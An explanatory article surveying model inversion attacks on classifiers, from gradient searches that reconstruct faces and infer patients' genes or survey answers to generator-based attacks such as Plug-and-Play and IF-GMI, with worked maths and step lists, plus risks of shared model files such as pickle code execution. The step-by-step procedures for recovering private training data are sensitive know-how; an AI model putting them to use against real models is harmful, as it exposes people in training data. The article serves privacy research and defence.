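# Model inversion attacks on classifiers, and what safe handling of model files can prevent

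## What a trained classifier and its file can reveal

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label an email "spam" or "not spam", match a scan to a diagnosis, or match a photograph of a face to a name. Developers train a classifier by fitting a large set of numbers to examples whose classes they already know. In a model inversion attack, the attacker starts with the trained classifier, picks a class, and searches for inputs that the classifier assigns to that class with high confidence. If the class is a person, the search can produce a recognisable picture of that person's face.

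Classifiers are often trained on medical records, survey answers or private photographs. Wen, Liu and colleagues observe in *SoK* (2025), a survey and benchmark of model inversion attacks, that owners who would never publish such data tend to release the model alone and assume this keeps the data private. The attacks are strongest when the attacker has the saved model file, which also carries risks unrelated to inversion.

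### A recogniser of forty faces

In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart trained three face recognisers using 400 black-and-white photographs, ten of each of forty people. They used seven photographs of each person for training and kept the other three for testing. Each picture is represented as a list of 10,304 numbers between 0 and 1, one per pixel, and each person is a class.

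Training adjusts a classifier's weights, which are numbers also called parameters. The simplest of the three recognisers, a softmax regression, has one weight for each combination of pixel and person, about 412,000 in total. Another, with a middle layer of 3,000 units, has about 31 million. The classifier uses the weights to turn the pixels into forty confidence scores, one per person, through multiplication and addition. These scores are probabilities, such as 0.91 for Anna and 0.03 for Ben. The classifier then returns the name with the highest score. Fredrikson and colleagues write this as f(x) = t(f̃(x)), where x is the picture, f̃ produces the scores and t picks the largest.

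Training corrects a classifier's weights in small steps, using the gradient. For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the classifier's error would change if that weight rose slightly. The training program shifts all the weights in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats. With the weights held fixed, the same calculus gives, for each pixel, the rate at which Anna's score would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The basic inversion attack, as Wen and colleagues describe it, differs from training only in that it adjusts the picture instead of the weights.

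The classifier's 412,000 weights contain information about Anna's face, although none of them is a photograph. The weights that raise Anna's score can only distinguish her from the other people if they reflect what her seven photographs have in common and the other people's photographs lack. Fang, Qiu and colleagues warn in their survey *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (2024) that people may mistakenly expect training to keep private samples secure inside the weights.

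*Confidently Wrong* (2026), a paper on defences, states the problem in general terms. A target classifier T, with weights θ, maps each input to a list of C probabilities, one per class. Its private training set consists of N pairs (xᵢ, cᵢ), each an input and its class. The attacker chooses a target class c and tries to reconstruct the private inputs labelled c. Attackers usually have some prior knowledge, and Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks*, add a term for it to their definition. This knowledge usually comes from a collection of other people's faces from the internet, from which the attacker learns what faces look like in general.

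In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) states that inversion produces representatives of a class that are semantically similar to the training images, but cannot directly reconstruct those images. How much this limits the privacy risk depends on the class. A representative image of "cat" doesn't reveal what any person looks like, but in the forty-face recogniser every training image in the class "Anna" shows Anna, so a good representative of that class is a likeness of her.

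### What a model file contains

Developers save a trained model to a file so that they don't have to repeat the training each time the program starts. *Model persistence*, part of the documentation for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, gives this reason for saving a model. Writing the model from memory to a file is called serialisation, and reading it back is called loading or deserialisation. Anyone who has the file can copy, email or upload it like any other.

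A model file contains mainly weights, but usually other data too. PyTorch is one of the main libraries for neural networks, and its *Serialization semantics* (2026) describes the usual arrangement. The developer saves a "state dict", a named collection of all the weights and some other arrays, such as running averages that some layers keep during training. DeepInversion, an inversion attack in the survey by Wen and colleagues, uses those averages as extra clues about the training data. The file is a ZIP archive that holds the arrays and an entry in Python's general-purpose pickle format, which records how to reconstruct the object.

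A file can also hold more than its maker meant to save. In an example from the same documentation, a programmer selects five numbers from an array of 999 and saves the selection. The file contains all 999 numbers because the selection shares memory with the original array, and PyTorch saves the whole array.

Inspecting a model file will not establish what it discloses. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) discusses secure facilities where researchers analyse confidential records, such as the health records of people in Scotland, and where staff check whatever leaves. Staff usually check an output by reading it, but a trained model is typically not human-readable, and most models would be too complex to check by hand even if they were. On this account, a checker's failure to find anything disclosive in a model is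 no evidence that the model is safe.

### Labels, scores or the whole file

An attacker's options depend heavily on how much access the owner gives. With label-only access, the attacker submits a picture and gets back only a name. Many services also return confidence scores, which help a great deal because the attacker can use them to tell whether a small change to the picture has brought it closer to the target. Both are forms of query access, which the security literature calls black-box. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights and can compute gradients directly.

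In 2015 Fredrikson and colleagues wrote that recovering a face from labels alone "would seem impossible". It no longer seems so, and Zhou and colleagues give label-only attacks a category of their own. In the original experiments, however, attacks were much faster with the model's weights than through queries. With the weights, reconstructing one face took 1.4 seconds on average for the softmax regression and about 21 minutes for the recogniser with 3,000 units. An attacker limited to queries had to estimate each gradient by changing the pixels one at a time, at about two queries per pixel, or some 20,000 queries for each step in a search of roughly 3,000 steps. At 70 milliseconds a query, Fredrikson and colleagues estimated that one face would take 50 to 80 days for either of their two larger networks. The softmax regression needed only a minute even by queries, so keeping a small model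 behind a service gave it little protection. The estimate of 50 to 80 days also assumes the most laborious way of approximating a gradient, and later attackers have found better ones.

Anyone with a copy of the model file has white-box access and can bypass every control that relies on a service between the attacker and the model. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, advises providers to watch for suspicious patterns of queries, suspend accounts, and limit how many queries one user can send in a given time. Its audit toolkit, *Information security and integrity*, lists query monitoring and rate limits among the measures an organisation should have. Attackers who run the file on their own machine need no account, leave no log that the owner can read, and can run as many queries as their hardware allows. The ICO acknowledges that providers who hand over a whole model will find monitoring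 harder, but still holds them responsible for assessing the risk to the people in the training data.

The file may also expose information that the service never returned. BigML, a company that hosts prediction models, let its customers publish decision trees, which classify by a sequence of simple questions, either for download or for queries only. The downloadable version included a count of the training records that had followed each path through the tree. Fredrikson and colleagues used these counts to infer survey respondents' answers about marital infidelity and pornography. On two such trees, their attack produced no false positives for people whose records were in the training data.

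NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data, because it wants to test defences against a worst case. In work on model inversion, the term instead means an attacker who has the weights but not the training data, since an attacker who already had the data would have nothing left to recover.

### Inversion and its neighbours

Other attacks also extract confidential information from trained models, and their names overlap. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) defines membership inference as determining whether a complete record the attacker already holds was in the training set. Confirming that it was can do harm even if nothing else is disclosed. In the ICO's example, a model that predicts when patients will leave hospital could reveal that a particular person had been a patient. Wen and colleagues call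 membership inference a decision problem and reconstruction a search problem. In reconstruction, the attacker has no candidate record to test and must find one among all possible inputs.

In attribute inference, which lies between the two, the attacker knows most of a person's record and tries to infer the missing field. Confusingly, the first attack called "model inversion" was attribute inference. Fredrikson and other colleagues studied a model that suggested doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and showed that someone who knew a patient's dose and other details could infer the patient's genetic marker. The ICO still defines inversion as learning more about people on whom the attacker already has some data, although its second example is reconstructing faces, for which the 2015 attacker needed only a name.

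In model theft, or model extraction, an attacker sends a model many queries and builds a working copy from the answers. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, count inversion among the attacks that a successful extraction makes possible. They classify attacks by direction, with inversion and membership inference running from model to data and extraction from model to model. NIST also notes that extraction is often a step towards the more powerful attacks available to someone who knows the weights.

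### Three routes to harm

A model file can cause harm in three ways. One is inversion, in which an attacker uses the weights to infer information about people in the training data.

The file can also contain the training records themselves, because some kinds of classifier store them by design. A k-nearest-neighbours model, for instance, classifies a new case by comparing it with stored examples, so the file has to include those examples. A recipient who can read the file can see them without an attack, so the ICO treats handing over such a model as a transfer of personal data.

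A model file can also run code on the machine that loads it. A pickle file consists of instructions that Python executes on loading, and whoever made the file chose those instructions. scikit-learn's documentation compares loading a pickle from an untrusted source to running a program from one. The victim is the person who loads the file, who may have no connection with anyone in the training data.

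These problems have different remedies. If the owner of the forty-face recogniser moves its weights from pickle to a format that can hold only arrays of numbers, people who load the new file no longer risk running a stranger's code. But the weights and gradients are unchanged, so the inversion search still takes 1.4 seconds. Deleting stray training records from the file would not change the weights either. Conversely, an attacker could still slip malicious code into a pickled copy of a classifier that resisted inversion perfectly.

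### Reading attack accuracy

Researchers usually express the success of inversion as attack accuracy, the share of reconstructions that an independent judge assigns to the attacked class. The judge is most often a second classifier, the evaluation classifier, which can identify the same people but played no part in the attack. Its top answer counts as its decision. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, measured an attack accuracy of 0.823 for an undefended recogniser trained on FaceScrub, a standard collection of face photographs. Some simple changes to the attack raised this to 0.969 for the same recogniser. Attack accuracy is not the share of training photographs recovered, and it is separate from the recogniser's own accuracy on new pictures, which was 0.943.

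Fredrikson and colleagues paid workers to pick the reconstructed person out of five photographs. The ICO's guidance cites 95% accuracy from that experiment but omits that the figure applies only to the softmax regression and to workers who had already proved good at the task. The average over all workers was above 80%, so the measured accuracy depends on who is judging as well as on the attack.

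## The basic attack: searching for an input that gives the target output

### A patient's gene from a dose of warfarin

The first inversion attack targeted a model that outputs a number, the dose of the drug warfarin a patient needs, instead of a class. Warfarin is hard to dose because the right amount can differ tenfold between patients. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, explain part of the difference. Medical researchers fitted a linear regression, a weighted sum that predicts the dose from those variants and from facts such as age, height, weight and race. Researchers often publish such models while keeping the patient records confidential. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) used the model to work backwards from a patient's dose to the patient's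 genes.

The attack tries every possible value of the unknown field. At the position in VKORC1 that matters for warfarin, a person has one of three combinations, G/G, A/G or A/A. The attacker fills in the patient's record three times, once with each combination, and runs the model on each completed record. A combination scores well if the predicted dose is close to the patient's real dose and if the combination is common. Write v for the candidate value, y for the real dose and f(x) for the dose that the model predicts from a completed record x. Then

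score(v) = Σ π(y, f(x)) · p₁(x₁) · p₂(x₂) · … · p_d(x_d)

where each pᵢ(xᵢ) is the frequency of that value among patients, and π(y, f(x)) is the probability of the real dose given the prediction. The sum covers every completed record that contains v and agrees with what the attacker knows, so an attacker who also lacks the patient's weight simply tries all the weights too. For π, the attacker can use a bell curve as wide as the model's typical error, which researchers often publish with the model.

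As an example with invented numbers, suppose the model predicts 45, 35 and 25 milligrams a week for G/G, A/G and A/A, which 36%, 34% and 30% of patients have. The patient takes 26 milligrams, and the typical error is 10. The predictions miss by 19, 9 and 1 milligrams, and the bell curve gives those misses relative weights of 0.16, 0.67 and almost 1. Multiplying the weights by the frequencies gives 0.059, 0.227 and 0.299. Dividing each result by their total gives probabilities of 10%, 39% and 51%, so the attacker guesses A/A, even though G/G is the most common combination among patients.

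If the fields are independent of one another, no other rule that uses only the model, its error and the frequencies has a lower expected error rate. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, call independence a very strong assumption, since the fields in a real record tend to be correlated.

Fredrikson and colleagues fitted the dosing model to 2,644 patients and held back another 853. Their data were already public in anonymised form and stood in for the confidential records that other warfarin studies use. The attack guessed VKORC1 correctly for up to 58% of patients, against 36% for always naming the most common combination. A regression trained on the records only to predict the gene did about five percentage points better than the attack. For CYP2C9, the attack was no more accurate than always naming the most common variant, which was right 75%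 of the time. Even a regression trained to predict CYP2C9 did no better than that.

### Survey answers from a published tree

The same scoring works on any model if the missing field has few possible values. In their 2015 study, Fredrikson and colleagues applied it to two decision trees that BigML customers had published. One came from a survey that the news site FiveThirtyEight commissioned on how Americans like their steak. The survey also asked whether respondents had ever cheated on a partner. The other tree came from the US General Social Survey, which included a question about watching X-rated films in the past year. After discarding incomplete answers, the researchers had 332 people from the steak survey and 16,127 from the General Social Survey.

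An attacker who can only query the decision tree estimates π from a published table of the tree's mistakes. An attacker who has downloaded the tree enters the answers they already know, finds which paths remain possible if the missing answer is "yes" and which if it is "no", and weights each path by the number of training records the file gives for it.

On the steak survey, every "yes" guess from the attack on the downloaded tree was correct, but the attack found only 21.1% of the people who had admitted cheating, which works out from the published percentages to 12 of 57. The query attack also found 12, but wrongly named two others. On the General Social Survey, about 60% of the query attack's "yes" guesses were wrong. The attack on the downloaded tree again made no wrong "yes" guesses, but it found just 0.7% of those who had answered "yes", or roughly twenty people.

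One figure for the General Social Survey can't be right as printed. The paper lists an accuracy of 80.3% for the attack and 82.0% for always guessing "no", but an attack that never wrongly guesses "yes" must be at least as accurate as always guessing "no" on the same people.

### A face from a name

A picture of 10,304 pixels has too many possible values to try one by one. For faces, Fredrikson and colleagues replaced the exhaustive list with a search that improves one picture step by step:

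1. Start from a blank picture, with every pixel at 0.
2. Define the cost of a picture x as c(x) = 1 − p(target class | x), so that the cost falls as the classifier's confidence in the target rises.
3. Compute the gradient of the cost with respect to the pixels and move a small distance against it, replacing x with x − λ∇c(x). The experiments used a step size λ of 0.1.
4. Clean up the picture if necessary, for instance by removing speckle.
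5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the cost no longer falls, then return the picture with the lowest cost.

In the experiments, the search stopped when the cost was at least as high as the highest cost in the previous 100 steps, or after 5,000 steps. An attacker who has a blurred photograph of the target can add a term to the cost that takes the photograph into account. The slower version of the attack, which uses queries, fails if the service rounds its confidence scores coarsely enough.

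Another stopping rule, which compares the cost with 0.99, contains an error that matters to anyone reimplementing the attack. The pseudocode ends the search when the cost is at or below 0.99, but the accompanying text gives the condition as at or above 0.99. A picture that gives all forty people equal scores already has a cost of 0.975, so the pseudocode as written would usually stop after one step. The number makes more sense as a target for the confidence score, which would mean a cost of 0.01.

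Step 4 did nothing for two of the three recognisers. The third, a stacked denoising autoencoder, compresses each picture into a shorter list of numbers, and the attacker searched among those lists. After each search step, the attack turned the list back into pixels, removed noise, sharpened the picture and compressed it again, which made the final face much clearer. The search took an average of 5.6 steps for the softmax regression and about 4,700 for the autoencoder.

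Fredrikson and colleagues hired workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to judge their reconstructions. A worker could pick one of the five photographs in a line-up or answer that the person was not there. The target appeared in 80% of the line-ups, in a photograph that the recogniser had never trained on. Another 10% of the tasks used a real photograph instead of a reconstruction, to check how well the workers could match faces at all. Three workers judged each line-up.

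For the softmax regression, 75% of all answers were correct, including correct answers of "not present". When the target was in the line-up, workers picked the right person up to 87% of the time, with the higher rates coming from a majority vote of the three. Guessing at random among the six answers would be right about 17% of the time. The "above 80%" average in the paper's introduction fits the identification rate better than the overall rate. The 95% figure comes from workers who had completed at least five of the tasks and got at least three quarters of them right.

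The other two recognisers gave worse pictures, a faint outline of a face from the network with 3,000 units and a blur from the autoencoder. Yet both were more accurate than the softmax regression, which misnamed 7.5% of new photographs, compared with 4.2% for the 3,000-unit network and 3.3% for the autoencoder. The plain search worked poorly even on networks with only one or two hidden layers, the layers of computation between the pixels and the final scores.

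### The search by hand

A classifier with two features is small enough to invert on paper. Let its confidence in the target class be

p = σ(2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The classifier's weights are 2 and −1, so the gradient of p with respect to the input is p(1 − p) · (2, −1). The attack minimizes 1 − p, so a gradient descent step of size 1 adds this gradient to the input.

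At the starting point (0, 0), p is σ(−0.5) = 0.378, and p(1 − p) is 0.235. The first step moves the input to (0.470, −0.235), where p is 0.663. There p(1 − p) is 0.224, so the second step adds (0.447, −0.224) and moves the input to (0.917, −0.459), where p is 0.857. The third step moves it to (1.162, −0.581), where p is 0.917. The steps shrink because p(1 − p) approaches zero as the classifier becomes more confident.

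All of these inputs are multiples of the weight vector (2, −1) because the search starts at zero and every step adds a positive multiple of that vector. The constant −0.5 affects the size of the steps but not their direction. The search has recovered the direction in which the two classes differ, but there may be no training record near the inputs it finds. For example, this classifier correctly separates target records at (1, 1) and (2, 2) from other records at (0, 1) and (1, 3). None of the four has a second feature below 1, but the search pushes that feature below zero because lower values favour the target class, so the reconstruction exaggerates what distinguishes that class.

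With forty people the search moves along a difference of weight vectors. If w_k is the list of weights for person k and p_k that person's current score, the gradient of Anna's score is

p_Anna · (w_Anna − Σ p_k w_k)

The sum is the average of everyone's weights, with each person counted in proportion to their current score. If Anna's weights start at zero, each training step adds a little of her photographs to them and subtracts a little of everyone else's. The reconstruction is therefore a blend of what her seven photographs have in common, with the features she shares with the other people toned down. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* describes the output of inversion as an average of the features that characterise a class.

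### Is it a leak if it holds for everyone?

If inversion recovers what is typical of a class, it may reveal nothing specific to the people in the training data. The warfarin results suggest this, because Fredrikson and colleagues guessed VKORC1 variants correctly only three percentage points more often for patients in the training set than for patients outside it. The gap persisted across 100 new splits of the data, so it was probably not chance. But a patient who had refused to take part would have been almost as exposed as one who had agreed.

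The computer scientist Frank McSherry raised this objection in a 2016 blog post, *Statistical inference considered harmful*, and *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* develops it. Suppose that training a model reveals a strong link between a visible trait and a genetic predisposition to some disease. The link is a scientific fact, so anyone who knows it can infer something about the genes of a person with the trait, whether or not that person's record was in the training set. The model's owner can't prevent this by choosing a different sample or training method, because any model accurate enough to be useful would contain the same link. A rule that a model must reveal nothing new about the people it is applied to would therefore forbid every useful model. pennmkse, a University of Pennsylvania account, credits McSherry with describing the distinction as one between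 "your secrets" and "secrets about you".

Researchers who accept the objection measure only how much more accurate an attack is on training records than on other records from the same population. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) defines this difference as the attacker's advantage. An attack that is equally accurate on both has an advantage of zero, even if it correctly guesses many people's secrets. By this measure, some published attacks leak nothing about the training set. *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (2022), for example, reports that its own attribute attacks were equally effective on records inside and outside that set.

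Jayaraman and Evans tested the objection more strictly by asking whether the attacker needed the model at all. They compared attribute attacks with imputation, a routine statistical method for filling gaps in a record from patterns in other records. On census data and Texas hospital records, earlier attacks did no better than imputation. Guessing the most common value beat three of the four attacks in three of the four settings. An attacker who had plenty of similar records therefore had little reason to use the model.

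When the attacker had fewer records, however, the model became more useful to them. In one experiment, the attacker had to name the 100 patients in a group who were most likely to be Hispanic. The researchers varied how many records the attacker held from the same population as the training data. Their own white-box attack looked for the units inside the network whose activity best tracked the sensitive value. The table gives the share of the 100 guesses that were right.

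| Records the attacker holds | Imputation, no model | Best query attack | Attack using the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

An attacker with 50 records and the weights did better than one with 500 records and no model, because the model file supplied knowledge of the population that the attacker would otherwise have had to collect. Jayaraman and Evans agree with the computer scientist Graham Cormode, who sees a privacy risk whenever a model lets someone infer facts about a person more accurately, even if that person was not in the training set. Salem and colleagues (2022), in *Let the Privacy Games Begin!*, leave the question open and define separate tests for harm to people in the training set and harm to similar people in general. An owner who has promised confidentiality to the people in the training set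 needs the first test, which compares them with outsiders, while an owner worried about the wider group needs the second.

McSherry's objection is strong for the warfarin model but much weaker for the survey trees. Fredrikson and colleagues trained 100 trees on random halves of each survey and compared how the attack did on people inside and outside the training half. Its precision, the share of "yes" guesses that were right, was as much as 70 percentage points higher for people in the training half. This is probably because some paths through a tree hold only a few respondents, so the counts on those paths describe those individuals more than the population.

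The objection is even weaker for face recognition. When each class is one person, what the classifier learns about Anna's class is about her, not about a wider population. If she had kept her photographs out of the training set, the classifier would have no class for her that an attacker could invert. The attack produces a likeness rather than one of her photographs, but the difference hardly matters to someone who wants to know what she looks like.

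*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* accepts this exception but argues that it is the only one. To show what happens with mixed classes, the paper reports inverting a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as "airplane", "cat" and "truck". None of the ten results showed a recognisable object. At best, as with the truck, they vaguely resembled the average of all the pictures in the class. This is weaker evidence about mixed classes than it seems, though, because the network was also deep (it had many layers), and the plain search fails on deep networks even when every class is a single person.

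### Why the plain search fails on deep networks

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, ran the 2015 search against three deep face recognisers, each trained on 30,000 colour photographs of 1,000 people, cropped and shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Attack accuracy was 0% on all three. The evaluation classifier used to judge the results identified the same people from real photographs 96% of the time, so its errors do not explain the failure. When the search started from a blurred photograph of the target, attack accuracy was still at most 1%.

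The search had nevertheless met its objective, because the target classifiers assigned the meaningless patterns to the intended people. Inputs that a classifier confidently places in a class, although a person would see nothing of the kind in them, are called adversarial examples. *Deep Models Under the GAN* (2017) recalls an earlier experiment in which small changes to pictures of a school bus, a temple and a dog made a network label them all as ostriches, although the pictures looked unchanged to a person. A deep network can divide up the space of possible pictures so freely that a vast region scores highly for "Anna", and hardly any of the pictures in it look like a face. Training shapes the network's outputs on photographs, but the cost 1 − p does not restrict the search to photographs.

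The search can also get stuck. In the two-feature example, every step points the same way and raises p. Once a network has even one hidden layer, the direction of the gradient changes from one input to another. The cost function can then have many local minima, points from which every small step increases it although much better inputs lie elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues found that the plain search ended at visually meaningless minima.

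Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, measured how badly the gradient points. Realistic pictures make up a tiny part of all possible pictures, and the usual assumption is that they form a thin curved surface, or manifold, inside the much larger space. From any realistic picture, a few directions lead along the surface to other realistic pictures, for instance by turning the head or widening the jaw. All other directions lead off it, into noise. The alignment score is the fraction of the gradient's length that remains after discarding everything that points off the surface:

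alignment = ‖Pg‖ / ‖g‖

Here g is the gradient and P keeps only the part of it along the surface. A score of 1 would mean that the gradient points entirely towards other realistic pictures. A random direction scores about √(k/d) for a surface with k directions in a space of d dimensions. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 dimensions, so with 256 directions along the surface a random vector would score about 0.14.

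Peng and colleagues found that two ordinary face recognisers had alignment scores of about 0.15 and 0.18, only marginally better than random directions. A score of 0.18 means that just 3% of the gradient's squared length lies along the surface. During an attack, the classifier's confidence in the target rose steadily while the alignment stayed low, so rising confidence does not show that the picture is becoming more lifelike.

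Peng and colleagues then retrained one recogniser to make its gradients follow the surface. As its alignment rose from 0.175 to 0.339, attack accuracy rose from 78% to 81%, even though the recogniser became slightly worse at naming new photographs. When they raised alignment to 0.406, the recogniser got worse again and attack accuracy fell to 70%. The experiment supports their explanation only modestly. It also used a later kind of attack than the plain search, one that confines the search to the output of an image generator, which is why it could reach 78% against a recogniser whose gradients were barely better than noise.

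## Using an image generator to make the search realistic

The plain search fails on deep networks because it isn't restricted to pictures that look like faces. Zhang and colleagues measured this failure and proposed the remedy that most later attacks have adopted. Before using the target classifier, the attacker trains a second network to generate faces, using photographs of other people from the internet. The search then runs over the inputs of this second network instead of over pixels, so every picture it tries looks at least roughly like a face.

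### Searching over codes instead of pixels

The second network is a generator, which turns a latent code (a short list of numbers, random at first) into a picture. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs as half of a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which pairs the generator G with a discriminator D, a network that scores pictures for realism. Training adjusts D to score real photographs above generated ones and adjusts G to produce pictures that D scores highly. This doesn't require the names of the people pictured, so the photographs can be unlabelled and need not show anyone in the classifier's private training set.

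The attacker then leaves G unchanged and searches for the code z that minimises

L_id(T(G(z)), c) + γ · L_prior(z)

where T is the target classifier and c the class under attack. The identity loss L_id is low when T confidently assigns the picture G(z) to c. Zhang and colleagues used −log p, where p is T's confidence in c. The prior loss L_prior is low when the picture looks real, and theirs was −D(G(z)). The number γ sets how much realism counts against confidence. They weighted the identity loss 100 times as heavily as the prior loss, which amounts to a γ of 0.01. Their search started from five random codes, took 1,500 steps from each and kept the result with the lowest identity loss.

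The two-feature classifier from the previous section shows what each term does. Its confidence was σ(2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5), and the plain search drifted to (1.16, −0.58), far from the real target records at (1, 1) and (2, 2). Suppose the two features are always equal in public data, so the generator is G(z) = (z, z). The confidence becomes σ(z − 0.5). Starting at z = 0 and descending −log p in steps of size 1, the search reaches z = 0.62 and then z = 1.09, close to a real record. If it continued, z would grow without limit, because a larger z always raises the confidence. A prior loss of z²/2, which penalises unusual codes, prevents this. With γ at 0.38, the search settles at z = 1. The classifier alone would have pushed the second feature below zero, so the generator is entirely responsible for that feature's positive value in the reconstruction.

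In a real network, the generator also filters the gradient. If g is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and the matrix J records how each pixel responds to a slight change in each number in the code, then the gradient with respect to the code is Jᵀg. A small step against this gradient changes the picture by roughly −ηJJᵀg, where η is the step size. Multiplying by JJᵀ removes any pattern of pixel changes that no change to the code can produce. Peng and colleagues, who used alignment scores to show how little of g points towards other realistic pictures, argue that this filtering explains why generative attacks succeed.

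Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on the three recognisers that the plain search had failed to invert. Those recognisers identified 1,000 people from CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, and the generator learned from photographs of the other celebrities. Attack accuracy rose from 0% to 28%, 44% and 46%. The attack recovered more from networks that recognised people more accurately. A generator used without the target classifier produced realistic faces but scored 0%, so the identities must have come from the classifier.

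### The Plug-and-Play Attack

These first reconstructions measured only 64 by 64 pixels. According to Fang and colleagues, attackers who trained their own generators had too few good photographs to go beyond that resolution. In *Plug & Play Attacks*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) instead used StyleGAN2, a ready-made, publicly available GAN. One version, trained on 70,000 high-quality face photographs from Flickr (the FFHQ dataset), can produce faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and an attacker can reuse it against any face classifier.

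StyleGAN2 works in two stages. It first converts the random code z into an intermediate code w, then turns w into a picture. The attack searches over w, because a change to w is more likely to alter one feature of the face without disturbing the others. It proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 2,000 random codes, generate a face from each, and crop and resize the faces to match the target classifier's usual input. Score each face and its mirror image with the classifier, and keep the 200 codes with the highest average confidence in the target person.
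2. Improve each of the 200 codes by gradient descent. At every step, crop the generated face at random before the classifier scores it, so that the code has to work for many versions of the picture.
3. Crop each finished face in 100 new random ways, more severely than before, and average the classifier's confidence over the crops. Keep the 50 faces with the highest averages.

The third step uses random cropping to filter out misleading results. Struppek and colleagues show three generated faces that look quite different from one another and from the target, although the classifier gave each a score close to 1. When the faces were randomly cropped, each one's average score fell to nearly 0. Faces that do resemble the target tend to keep their scores, so the attacker can select them using only the classifier, without a photograph of the target.

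The attack reached 94% accuracy on ResNeSt-101, a deep network trained on FaceScrub's 530 actors and actresses. Struppek and colleagues then removed parts of the attack one at a time. Without the final selection, accuracy fell to 80%. Choosing the starting codes at random reduced accuracy by only about four percentage points, and leaving out the random crops during the search reduced it by less than two. The attack has no prior loss, so γ is zero, and adding one based on a discriminator lowered accuracy to 79%. Struppek and colleagues had expected this, since a discriminator pulls faces towards the style of the public photographs and away from that of the private ones.

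The attack is also fast, producing 200 faces in about five minutes on a single graphics processor. An earlier method that fits a separate statistical model to each person needed between 35 minutes and two hours per person.

### A loss that keeps its gradient

Earlier generative attacks, including Zhang and colleagues', used the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the classifier's confidence in the target class. The classifier computes its confidence from raw scores called logits, one per class, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the target's logit is p − 1. The gradient's size therefore falls from 0.5 at a confidence of 0.5 to 0.01 at 0.99 and 0.001 at 0.999. As a result, the search makes its large changes early and almost stops once the classifier is confident, so a starting face that has the wrong jaw but quickly reaches a high score keeps the wrong jaw.

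Struppek and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the Poincaré distance, a measure from hyperbolic geometry:

d(u, v) = arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)))

Here u is the list of logits divided by the sum of their absolute values. The goal v is a list with 0.9999 for the target class and 0 for every other class. The distance grows rapidly near the edge of the space, where v lies.

Dividing the logits this way keeps u far from the goal even when the confidence is nearly perfect. Suppose a classifier has 530 classes, and the target's logit is 20 while the others are half 1 and half −1. The confidence in the target is then 0.999998, and the cross-entropy gradient is almost zero. But the target's entry in u is 20/549, or about 0.04, and the goal is 0.9999, so the gap still drives the search to change the face.

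Replacing the Poincaré loss with cross-entropy lowered attack accuracy from 94% to 76%, a bigger drop than from removing any other single component of the attack. The fading gradient therefore matters, but hyperbolic geometry may not be the best fix, because other attacks avoid the problem by simply maximising the target's logit. The Poincaré loss doesn't improve the gradient's direction, since Peng and colleagues found that pixel gradients were very noisy with both losses.

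### Fitting the generator to the target

A general face generator rarely produces the people in the private training set, so several attacks use the target classifier to adapt the generator before or during the search. KEDMI, from 2021, gives the discriminator the target classifier's confidence scores for the public photographs during training. It also looks for a range of codes for each person instead of just one. PLG-MI picks the public photographs that the target classifier scores highest for each private class and uses them to train a generator that produces faces for a requested class. *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network*, the PLG-MI paper, argues that earlier attacks underused the target model's capability and so had to search a vague, tangled space.

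The attacker has to train such a generator again for every new target, and the generator can fit the public photographs too closely. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at GAN Priors*, proposed IF-GMI, which keeps the ready-made StyleGAN2 and searches more of it. A generator is a chain of blocks. The early ones determine pose and face shape, and the later ones determine details such as whether the eyes are open. IF-GMI first finds a good w, as the Plug-and-Play Attack does. It then optimises the output of the first block directly, then the output of the second, and so on for a few blocks. At each block, a limit on the total change keeps the picture from becoming badly distorted.

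Qiu and colleagues compared the attacks on a smaller deep network, ResNet-18, that had been trained on FaceScrub. They ran each attack with public photographs from FFHQ and again with MetFaces, a set of 1,336 faces from artworks in the Metropolitan Museum of Art.

| Attack | Attack accuracy, FFHQ photographs | Attack accuracy, MetFaces artworks |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' original | 13.1% | 3.8% |
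| KEDMI | 12.7% | 0.3% |
| PLG-MI | 75.8% | 43.8% |
| Plug-and-Play | 96.2% | 62.8% |
| IF-GMI | 97.9% | 94.9% |

IF-GMI did almost as well starting from paintings and sculptures as from photographs. Searching inside the generator lets the attack produce faces that the generator would hardly ever produce from a code alone. IF-GMI's faces were also closer to the private photographs than the Plug-and-Play Attack's, as measured by FaceNet, a separate face-recognition network. This suggests that the extra freedom did not lead the search back to meaningless patterns. The limit on changes contributed little, since removing it lowered attack accuracy only from 94.7% to 94.5% in a test on 100 people from CelebA.

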